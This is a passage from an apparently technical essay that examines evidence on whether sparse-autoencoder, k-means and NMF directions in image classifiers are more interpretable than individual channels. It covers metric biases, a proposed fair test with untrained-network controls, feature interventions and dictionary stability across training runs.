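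Klindt and colleagues tested whether centroids are special by scoring points along a straight line from one centroid to another. The index was high at both ends and dropped sharply between them, which they take as support for the k-means directions. But they chose pairs of clusters that were far apart and ranked images by distance. Few images are likely to lie halfway between two distant clusters, so the five images nearest the midpoint will be scattered. We should therefore expect this drop in any data that forms clusters.

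Another of their results has a similar problem. The index is an average of LPIPS similarity, and they also built a map of the images from the LPIPS distances between them. They found that units with a higher index have top images that lie closer together on this map, and they conclude that more interpretable units are more sparsely active. But the two measures would agree even if sparsity had nothing to do with interpretability.

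However, the comparison is only partly circular. LPIPS relies on a different network from the one under study, and k-means also led when Klindt and colleagues compared images by colour or class label. If the ResNet50 had placed unrelated images close together, k-means would have grouped them and scored badly. K-means also led in the hardest version of the simulated task, which used images from the middle of the activation range. Tight clusters alone don't explain that result, because images close to a centroid must have similar activations, but those at an average distance can lie in any direction from it.

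A simple control would replace each centroid with the activation vector of a randomly chosen image, rank the other images in the same way as for k-means, and calculate the index. If these vectors scored as well as the centroids, the high scores would show only that nearby activation vectors come from similar images. If the centroids scored clearly higher, clustering would be contributing to their scores. Ranking images by dot product for every kind of unit would also remove the advantage k-means gets from using distance.

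### Rare features and large dictionaries

A feature that is active on few images often has similar exemplars simply because it covers a narrow category. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more of these features. If an SAE allows $K$ active features at a time and has $m$ features in total, each feature is active on an average share of

$$\frac{K}{m}$$

of its inputs. With 32 active features and 16 features per channel, as in Bozoukov's SAEs, the average in a layer of 512 channels is 0.4%. Doubling the dictionary with the same number of active features would halve this share.

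A broad feature can then split into several narrow ones. A hypothetical example shows how this affects a similarity score. It has 100,000 photographs in ten categories of 10,000 each. One category is dogs, with 100 breeds and 100 photographs of each. Two photographs of the same breed have a similarity of 0.7, other pairs within a category have 0.5, and pairs from different categories have 0.1.

| Unit | Responds to | Share of photographs | Average similarity |
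|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Dogs and vehicles | 20% | 0.30 |
| Broad feature | Dogs | 10% | 0.50 |
| Narrow feature | One breed of dog | 0.1% | 0.70 |

The step from 0.30 to 0.50 comes from separating two unrelated patterns, which is what a dictionary is supposed to do. The step from 0.50 to 0.70 comes from splitting a category that was already monosemantic. Comparing the channel with the narrow feature would show a gain of 0.40, but only half of it would reflect greater monosemanticity.

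Averages over a dictionary can exaggerate this effect. A small dictionary with one broad feature per category has an average similarity of 0.50. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces the dog feature with 100 breed features and leaves the other nine alone. Its 109 features average 0.68, although nothing has changed for 90% of the photographs. If we weight each feature by how often it is active, the average is 0.52.

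Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found that this weighting can reverse a real comparison. They studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of a network component from its input, in a small language model. In one version, each feature could only be on or off. These binary features were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones in every layer tested by a simple average, but often less interpretable when features were weighted by how often they fired.

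The reason was a small group of binary features that fired extremely often and were usually hard to interpret. The most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, while none of the ordinary features fired on more than 10%. A simple average gives each of these frequent features the same weight as a feature that almost never fires.

The number of features can also make a comparison misleading when researchers report only the best ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) does this in its main comparison, which applies the paper's Monosemanticity Score to the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The table gives the range of scores across five layers for one type of SAE.

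| Units | Highest Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|
| Original units | 0.01 |
| SAE with the same number of units | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| SAE with 64 times as many units | 1.00 |

The best feature in a large dictionary will usually score higher than the best in a small one, even if the two dictionaries are equally good. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64,000 about 4.3. The rise to 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that features in the larger dictionary are typically clearer. The gap between the original units and the SAE of equal size can't come from the number of units, but it could come from how often the units fire, because the SAE was limited to about 20 active features per image and the original units had no such limit.

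Rare features can also be at a disadvantage. If we draw exemplars from a unit's top 150 images and a feature is active on only 60, the other 90 don't activate it at all. Even a perfectly monosemantic feature would then look incoherent. Pach and colleagues avoided a fixed number of top images partly because units differ in how specialized they are.

We could separate the effects by plotting coherence against firing frequency for channels and dictionary features, then comparing units that fire equally often. To test splitting directly, we could take two features that share a nearest channel, mix their exemplars, and ask people whether they see one kind of thing or two. The dictionary has split a category if people see one kind, such as dogs of different breeds, and has separated a polysemantic channel if they see two, such as cats and cars.

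### Weak activations and excluded features

A feature's strongest examples can also make it look more interpretable than it is. Quirke and colleagues show an ordinary transcoder feature that fires within documentation in Python code when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but in many different contexts when its activation is in the bottom 30%. A test based on the strongest examples would find only one clear meaning.

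This affects both channels and features, but a fixed number of exemplars covers different shares of their activity. The top 150 images include 15% of the active images for a feature that is active on 1,000 of 50,000 images, but only 0.6% for a channel that is active on 25,000. The test therefore covers much less of the channel's behaviour and may make the channel look more interpretable than it is.

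Scores that include every image can have the opposite bias. The Monosemanticity Score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, but the activations of CLIP's original units can be negative. If a unit's activations range from −10 to 10, an image with an activation of 0 gets a weight of 0.5. Almost every image then counts, so the score is close to the similarity of two random images, even if the unit's strongest exemplars are very similar. This probably explains why even the best original units scored only 0.01.

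Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment. They asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. But each set contained highly activating images, so the study supports the score as a measure of how alike such images look. It doesn't show whether people would give the original units ratings as low as their scores when weak activations are included.

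For channels in a convolutional network, ReLU sets the minimum activation to zero, so the problem is smaller. The problem would return if a researcher scored channels before ReLU and SAE features after it.

Excluding some features can matter just as much. Dead features have no exemplars, and Filus and Pokuciński give a score of 0 to any feature that isn't active on any image, which lowers the average. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues excluded SAE features that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per network. They cite "Dense SAE latents are features, not bugs" for this rule, although that paper's title suggests that dense features are meaningful.

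A dictionary's average score depends heavily on which features we count and how we weight them. Suppose that a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 300 are dead, 690 are active on 0.5% of images and score 0.6, and ten are active on 30% of images and score 0.2. The average is 0.59 across the live features, 0.42 if we count dead features as zero, and 0.41 if we weight the live features by how often they are active.

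| Features counted | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither dead nor very frequent ones | 0.60 |
| All live features | 0.59 |
| All features, with dead ones scored as 0 | 0.42 |
| All live features, weighted by how often they are active | 0.41 |

The ten very frequent features make up 1% of the dictionary but almost half of its activity. Leaving them out may be reasonable to study the other features, but in a comparison with channels it is reasonable only if the same rule applies to the channels, many of which are active on more than 10% of positions.

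Leaving out dead features does little harm as long as the researcher reports how many there are, because they take no part in reconstructing the activations and nobody studying an image would come across one. In the six vision transformers of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, at most 2.5% of features were dead.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare channels with SAE features from the same layer of a network such as InceptionV1 or ResNet50. It would need to meet several conditions:

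1. Train the SAEs on one set of images and take every exemplar and test image from another. Use the same second set for all units.
2. Include an SAE with as many features as the layer has channels, as well as larger ones with the same number of active features.
3. Draw channels and features independently and at random. Apply any exclusion rule to both, and report how many units it removes.
4. Compare units that are active equally often, and report a second average weighted by activity.
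5. Show images from the whole activation range, and report results separately for strong and weak activations.
6. Score principal components and random directions in the same way.

Colin and colleagues seem to have fitted each NMF dictionary to images that could later appear as its exemplars, so the directions may reflect peculiarities of those images. This could not have happened with the channels, because the network learned them from different photographs.

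Matching firing frequency takes more care because channels are often active at far more positions than SAE features. Network Dissection partly solves this by setting each channel's threshold so that the channel exceeds it at 0.5% of positions, which makes all channels count as active equally often. The same rule would work for principal components, random directions, and SAE features that are active at at least 0.5% of positions. Comparing rarer features would require a higher threshold. Because thresholds discard weak activations, researchers would also have to report what happens below them.

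Principal components would serve as the dense baseline, showing how much of the gain comes just from fitting directions to the data. Some random directions should also have a trained sparse encoder, because a plain dot product with a random direction would be too easy to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of an SAE that had to keep its directions close to their random starting values. Language models wrote and checked a description of each feature, and the average score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Sparse activation can therefore produce high scores even when the directions are almost arbitrary.

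An untrained copy of the network would also be a useful comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores can fail to separate trained transformers from random ones.

The test also needs more than one measure of interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapted a method from language models to SAEs trained on vision transformers and similar image encoders. A program captions each patch of an image. A language model then guesses what a feature responds to, using the captions and activations from five images that strongly activate it. A language model uses this guess to predict the feature's activation on the patches of ten new images, five that strongly activate it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

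The researchers checked this score in a user study, then compared it with standard measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the Monosemanticity Score. The standard measures didn't correlate with the new score or with one another. A dictionary could therefore score better than channels on one measure and worse on another, and a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could support either conclusion. Human judgments should decide the main comparison, and automated scores chosen in advance should be used to cover more units.

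Several recent studies meet some of these conditions, but none of those below meets them all.

| Condition | Study that meets it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of units | Klindt and colleagues, with 256 clusters and 256 channels | Equal firing frequency, human judgments of clusters |
| Equal numbers of units | Pach and colleagues, with an SAE as wide as the layer | Equal firing frequency, a convolutional network |
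| Scores weighted by firing frequency | Quirke and colleagues | Images, original units |
| Examples from the whole activation range | Gorton | Random sampling, independent judges |
| The same starting images for every network | *Capability ≠ Interpretability* | Channels, a convolutional network |
| Nearly random directions with a sparse encoder | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Exemplars judged by people |

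The sampling method in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* would adapt well to channels. Colin and colleagues took one image from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three SAE features that mattered most to the network's prediction on each image, which gave 1,677 trials per network. Features that mattered for several images came up several times, so the method gives more weight to features that the network uses often.

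Selecting the three most important features for each image doesn't give a random sample of the dictionary. For CLIP, the trials covered only 545 of 7,680 features, or 7%. But a researcher could select channels in the same way, and so compare the units that someone would look at when explaining a prediction. A separate random sample would show how clear a typical unit is.

A random sample of about 140 SAE features and 140 channels would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy, if accuracy varies between units as much as it did in the pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 15 points. A 5-point difference is roughly the size of the gain Colin and colleagues found in two of their three experiments. Each additional dictionary or baseline would need about 140 units of its own, and comparisons within narrow bands of firing frequency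 would need more.

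## Whether a coherent direction is a feature the network has learned

Suppose that someone ran such a test and SAE features won, because people matched their exemplars more reliably than those of channels at every activation level. It would be natural to conclude that each feature is something the network has learned to detect. But that conclusion depends on more than exemplars. In full, the argument is:

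1. The images that activate the direction most strongly show one pattern.
2. The direction responds to the same pattern when it is only weakly active.
3. The response is a result of training, so an untrained network would not have it.
4. Later layers use the direction to compute the network's output.
5. The direction is a unit of the network's own, not one of many equally good ways to divide up the same activations.

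For strong activations, the human experiments are good evidence, at least for NMF directions. There is less evidence on weak activations, and some of it comes from language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored descriptions of features on randomly chosen pieces of text, leaving out the strongest examples. Scores fell significantly, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. The paper argues that this test probably understates their advantage, because a sparse feature is less active on any given piece of text.

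Similar exemplars can't show whether training produced a direction, whether the network uses it, or whether another dictionary would have served as well.

### Clusters beat channels before training

Klindt and colleagues repeated their simulated forced-choice task on an untrained version of their network, with random weights. The k-means directions were already more predictable than the channels, so their lead in the trained network is not by itself evidence of learning. Klindt and colleagues plot the gap in the untrained network but don't state its size, so we can't tell how much of the lead was there before training.

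Training changed what the units respond to. Before training, the simulated participant could easily predict both channels and k-means directions from colour. After training, class labels predicted them better.

Part of the explanation may be that Klindt and colleagues averaged each channel over the whole image. For a single filter without ReLU, and ignoring the edges of the image, that average is

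$$\bar a = b + \sum_c W_c\,\bar x_c$$

where $\bar x_c$ is the image's average amount of red, green or blue, $W_c$ is the sum of the filter's weights on that colour, and $b$ is a constant. The average therefore depends only on the image's average colour, whatever the weights are. ReLU adds some sensitivity to contrast and texture. The layer in the experiment comes after several rounds of filtering and ReLU, so the formula is only a rough guide to it.

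This also suggests why clusters might beat channels without any learning. A random filter that weights red and green equally and ignores blue will respond as strongly to a yellow image as to a white one. A cluster fixes the average red, green and blue, so it can separate yellow from white even though the network hasn't learned anything about either colour.

### Structure that was already in the images

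One reply is that the untrained network is not a fair null case, because photographs already contain recurring patterns and random weights may scramble these patterns without destroying them.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose an input is a sum of a few patterns, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the patterns and $z$ holds their strengths, most of which are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

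$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths are the same, and so just as sparse. If an SAE recovers the new directions, its features will respond to real patterns in the input. On this account, the features are coherent because the images contain coherent patterns, which the network has merely passed on.

The paper also reports some evidence for another explanation, that random networks can create sparse structure of their own. A small untrained network received two kinds of artificial data, one built from sparse features and the other unstructured noise. The sparse inputs were much easier than the noise to reconstruct from a few active features, but the network's outputs for the two differed much less in this respect. An SAE might therefore find sparse directions that reflect the architecture rather than the data. The paper leaves open which explanation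 matters more.

Under either explanation, a direction's coherence doesn't show that the network has learned it. An untrained network's features still describe something real if the network preserves patterns from the images, but they may not if the network creates the sparsity itself.

### SAEs on randomized language models

The main experiment in the same paper used SAEs trained on the original Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

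Trained and randomized models often had similar scores, particularly the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control where the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. The scoring method can therefore detect a lack of structure, which makes the high scores for randomized models harder to dismiss.

The type of randomization also mattered. Copies with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights behaved more like the trained model than copies with the weights from the start of training did. A test on an image classifier should probably include both kinds of copy, since the trained weights may differ greatly in scale from the initial ones.

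A different measure did separate trained models from randomized ones. In trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, but in randomized models they still responded to only one word or a few. This resembles the shift from colour to class labels in the ResNet50. In both cases, what the features responded to changed more than how coherent they were, so a comparison with an untrained network should measure both.

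Two papers cite the language-model study by Bricken and colleagues for results that seem to conflict. Klindt and colleagues cite it as finding directions in untrained models that are more interpretable than neurons. The Pythia paper cites it as finding that interpretability scores distinguish trained models from random ones. Both can be true, because a trained model's features can score higher than an untrained model's features, while the untrained model's features still score higher than its neurons.

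The Pythia paper also mentions earlier work on board games, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. It suggests that words are a special case because a rare word is already a sparse, meaningful unit in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be. Images probably fall in between, since colour and simple texture are available almost directly from the pixels but "dog" is not. I therefore expect an untrained network to match a trained one more closely in early layers than in late ones, though the experiment on Klindt and colleagues' early layer can't test this.

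### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network but prevents the SAE from learning properly. The mildest version is the near-random SAE described earlier, whose features scored 0.88 against 0.90 for a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs with completely random directions and SAEs with a random encoder, on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The table gives two of the results, explained variance for one type of SAE and the editing score for another.

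| SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Completely random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The near-random SAE does about as well as the trained one, but the completely random versions are clearly worse on both measures. This matters because the near-random SAE has more freedom than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction $d$ can satisfy this as

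$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training prefers. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that has nothing to do with $r$. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given target.

The encoder matters even more for exemplars, because it determines which inputs activate a feature. In the near-random SAE, the encoder was trained without constraints. When the encoder's weights were random, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So good scores don't require fully trained directions, but the experiment doesn't show that random features usually look as coherent as learned ones.

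Random directions did match trained ones on one test. A simple classifier that used only the single most useful feature to recognize a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, had an accuracy of 0.70 with both SAEs. The paper attributes this kind of result to the size of the dictionary, since one of tens of thousands of features will often match a concept by chance. A researcher who searches a large dictionary for a "dog" feature could also find a chance match.

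These results, like those for Pythia, come from text transformers. Among the controls described here, only the one by Klindt and colleagues used a convolutional network. The baselines also differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found that individual coordinates in the residual stream (the main sequence of activations that runs through a transformer) were no more interpretable than random directions. AlexNet's channels, however, had far more unique detectors than random directions did. Numbers from language models therefore shouldn't be applied to image classifiers.

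### How large a gap would show learning

An untrained control can answer two questions. Suppose people did the forced-choice task with channels and SAE features from a trained network and from an untrained copy, with these invented results:

| Network | Channels | SAE features | Lead of SAE features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66% | 72% | 6 |
| Trained | 78% | 86% | 8 |

Training has made SAE features 14 points more coherent, which would be good evidence that they reflect learning if channels had not also gained 12 points. Only 2 points of the SAE features' 8-point lead over channels therefore depend on training. The dictionary would still have a real advantage, but most of it would come from fitting directions to activations of any kind.

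The difference is evidence of learning only if it is larger than the variation between units and between untrained copies, since one set of random weights may be unusually easy or hard to interpret. To detect a 5-point change in the lead, a study would need about 280 units in each of the four groups. This is twice the earlier per-group estimate for comparing features with channels in one network, because the calculation involves four averages instead of two.

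The same reasoning applies to the gains of 4.4 to 8.9 points that Colin and colleagues measured. If NMF directions scored 4 points higher than channels in an untrained ResNet50 or VGG16, that difference would account for most of the gain in two of the three experiments. If they scored no higher, the gains would be much stronger evidence that the directions are learned features.

An average doesn't show which individual features are learned. To test one feature, we could try to predict its activation on new images using a dictionary from the same layer of an untrained copy of the network. If some feature from the untrained copy rises and falls with it almost perfectly, as might happen for overall colour, training wasn't needed to produce it. If no feature from several untrained copies comes close, as I would expect for a dog-face feature, training is the obvious explanation.

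### How sensitive the class score is

A network can learn a direction without making much use of it. To check that their NMF directions mattered to the output, Colin and colleagues used a measure called gradient times input. For a channel with activation $a_k$ and a direction $d$ with strength $z$, it works out as

$$I_k = a_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}, \qquad I_d = z\sum_k d_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

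where $f$ is the class score. Each value estimates how much the score would fall if we removed the channel or direction, assuming that the score changes in a straight line. They calculated it over the 300 images that activated each unit most, and then compared each direction with its matched channel.

| Network | Pairs | Average difference, direction minus channel | Standard deviation | p-value |
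|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.36 |
| VGG16 | 77 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

In ResNet50, the average difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.0002 to 0.0006, so any average difference is small compared with the variation between pairs. In VGG16, dictionary features are more important by about 0.4 standard deviations. The directions at least play a role in the network and are not just by-products of the fitting method, which is what Colin and colleagues wanted to establish.

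The measure doesn't show that a direction has a single meaning, because a mixture gets its importance from its channels. In the invented two-channel layer, suppose the score for "car" is the sum of the two channels. At strength 1, the car direction (0.6, 0.8) and the direction (0.8, 0.6) both have an importance of 1.4. But the second direction matches none of the three patterns, and its dot product is 0.96 with the car pattern and 0.8 with the cat pattern.

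Polysemantic channels can do well on this measure for a similar reason. A channel that responds to cats and cars can raise the cat score for photographs of cats and the car score for photographs of cars, so it is important in both cases. The measure doesn't penalize it for having two meanings.

### Removing or strengthening a feature

Changing a feature and running the rest of the network is a more direct test than estimating the effect from gradients. Stevens and colleagues describe a careful way to do this with an SAE. They encode an activation vector, change one feature's strength, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. The reconstruction error cancels out, which leaves

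$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ and $f_i'$ are the old and new strengths. The whole intervention is therefore a step along one decoder direction, and flaws elsewhere in the reconstruction don't affect the result.

In their main example, a network trained to recognize bird species identifies a blue jay. When they suppress a feature that responds to blue feathers, the prediction changes to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is stronger evidence than high sensitivity, because the output changes as the feature's exemplars would lead us to expect. But the network is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, and we can't judge from one example how often such edits work.

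The evidence for convolutional classifiers is weaker. When Sharma set SAE features in ConvNeXt to zero, no predictions changed. The classifier may have had enough other information, as Sharma suggests, or it may make little use of these directions, even though their exemplars look coherent. Removing several related features together, or adding a feature where it is normally absent, would help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier uses the landing-gear feature, adding it to a photograph that hides the landing gear should raise the score for the Boeing 737 more than other scores.

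Interventions need controls, just as exemplars do. In the table of SAEs with random parts, the editing score measures whether changing some features alters one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The SAE with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, not very far below the trained one. The researchers train a mask to select which features to change, so the features only have to work as a group. Suppressing a single feature is a stricter test. Good controls for it would be a step of the same length along the nearest channel and another along a random direction.

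### Dictionaries that differ between runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can give different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) studied this in SAEs trained on language models, including some with about 32,000 features on a layer of Pythia-160M.

An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. To match them, the paper used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of the two SAEs so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Features with a close partner count as shared, and the others are orphans. The shared fraction tended to be higher for smaller models, and for smaller SAEs on the same model. If the same is true of image classifiers, Gorton's dictionary with two directions per channel may be more stable than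 Bozoukov's with 16, but this is a guess.

Dictionaries can differ between runs because several are equally good. Suppose a layer represents curves at every angle, and an SAE has room for twelve curve features. One run might place them at 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, and another at 15°, 45°, 75° and so on. Both sets cover the full circle equally well and are easy to understand, so it would be odd to ask which twelve angles the network really uses.

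They can also differ because training fails to find the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 directions and the correct average number of active features. The table shows how many of the true features each SAE recovered.

| Type of SAE | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
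|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the harder case, so the difference did not show up in reconstruction quality. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones. TopK, which did best, is the k-sparse method Bozoukov used on InceptionV1. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features only on average, and the paper suggests that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

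The artificial problem may be harder than the one in a convolutional layer. It has 32 features per dimension, and according to the paper, recovery was easier in earlier tests with about two per dimension. Nobody knows the ratio for a layer of InceptionV1, or whether the layer has a fixed list of features.

### Archetypal SAEs

Colin and colleagues preferred NMF partly because it is more stable. They cite *Archetypal SAE*, a 2025 paper by Fel, Lubana and colleagues, on the sensitivity of SAE training to its settings. That paper also proposes a remedy, which is to build each direction from real activation vectors:

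$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here the $c_j$ are activation vectors, or points that summarize them, and each direction is a weighted average of these points. This keeps the SAE's directions near the data, so they can vary less between runs. If the activations come after ReLU, the directions also can't have negative entries, which answers the other objection Colin and colleagues raise to SAEs.

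In the two-channel example, the allowed directions lie in the triangle between the cat, car and horse vectors. This rules out (−0.6, 0.8), which no image could produce. But it still allows (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between cat and horse, so the restriction alone doesn't guarantee monosemantic features.

Reproducibility helps rule out accidents of one training run, but it can't show that a direction has one meaning. PCA gives the same directions, apart from their signs, every time we run it on the same data, yet its first component in this example contrasts cats with horses. Channels are also fixed for a given network, including the one that responds to both cats and cars.

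### Several useful decompositions

Instability between training runs is weaker evidence against a single feature than against a whole dictionary. If one run finds a dog-face feature and another doesn't, the second dictionary may have used its limited number of features for other patterns. We could check whether the missing feature is a sum of two features in the other dictionary, or part of a broader one, as happens with feature splitting. If it is, the two SAEs have divided the same pattern differently. If nothing in the other dictionary corresponds to it, we should ask for evidence from interventions before treating it as something the network has learned.

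The idea that a dictionary is *the* list of features in a layer is harder to defend. One response is to stop looking for such a list and treat dictionaries as alternative descriptions of the layer. Similarly, we can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. The first is convenient for a computer screen and the second for someone choosing paint, and neither is the true description.

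On this view, a small dictionary with one feature for dogs and a large one with a feature for each breed can both be right. Which is better depends on whether we want to explain how the network distinguishes dogs from cars or huskies from malamutes. Similarly, the SAE's penalty affects how far the double-curve feature in mixed3b splits into two curves.

Some dictionaries are still better than others. A useful one has to predict what the network will do on new images or after an intervention better than channels or random directions do. Saying that a layer has a landing-gear feature would then mean that at least one dictionary that passes those tests contains such a feature. A count, such as 4,000 features in a layer, would depend more on the dictionary than on the layer.
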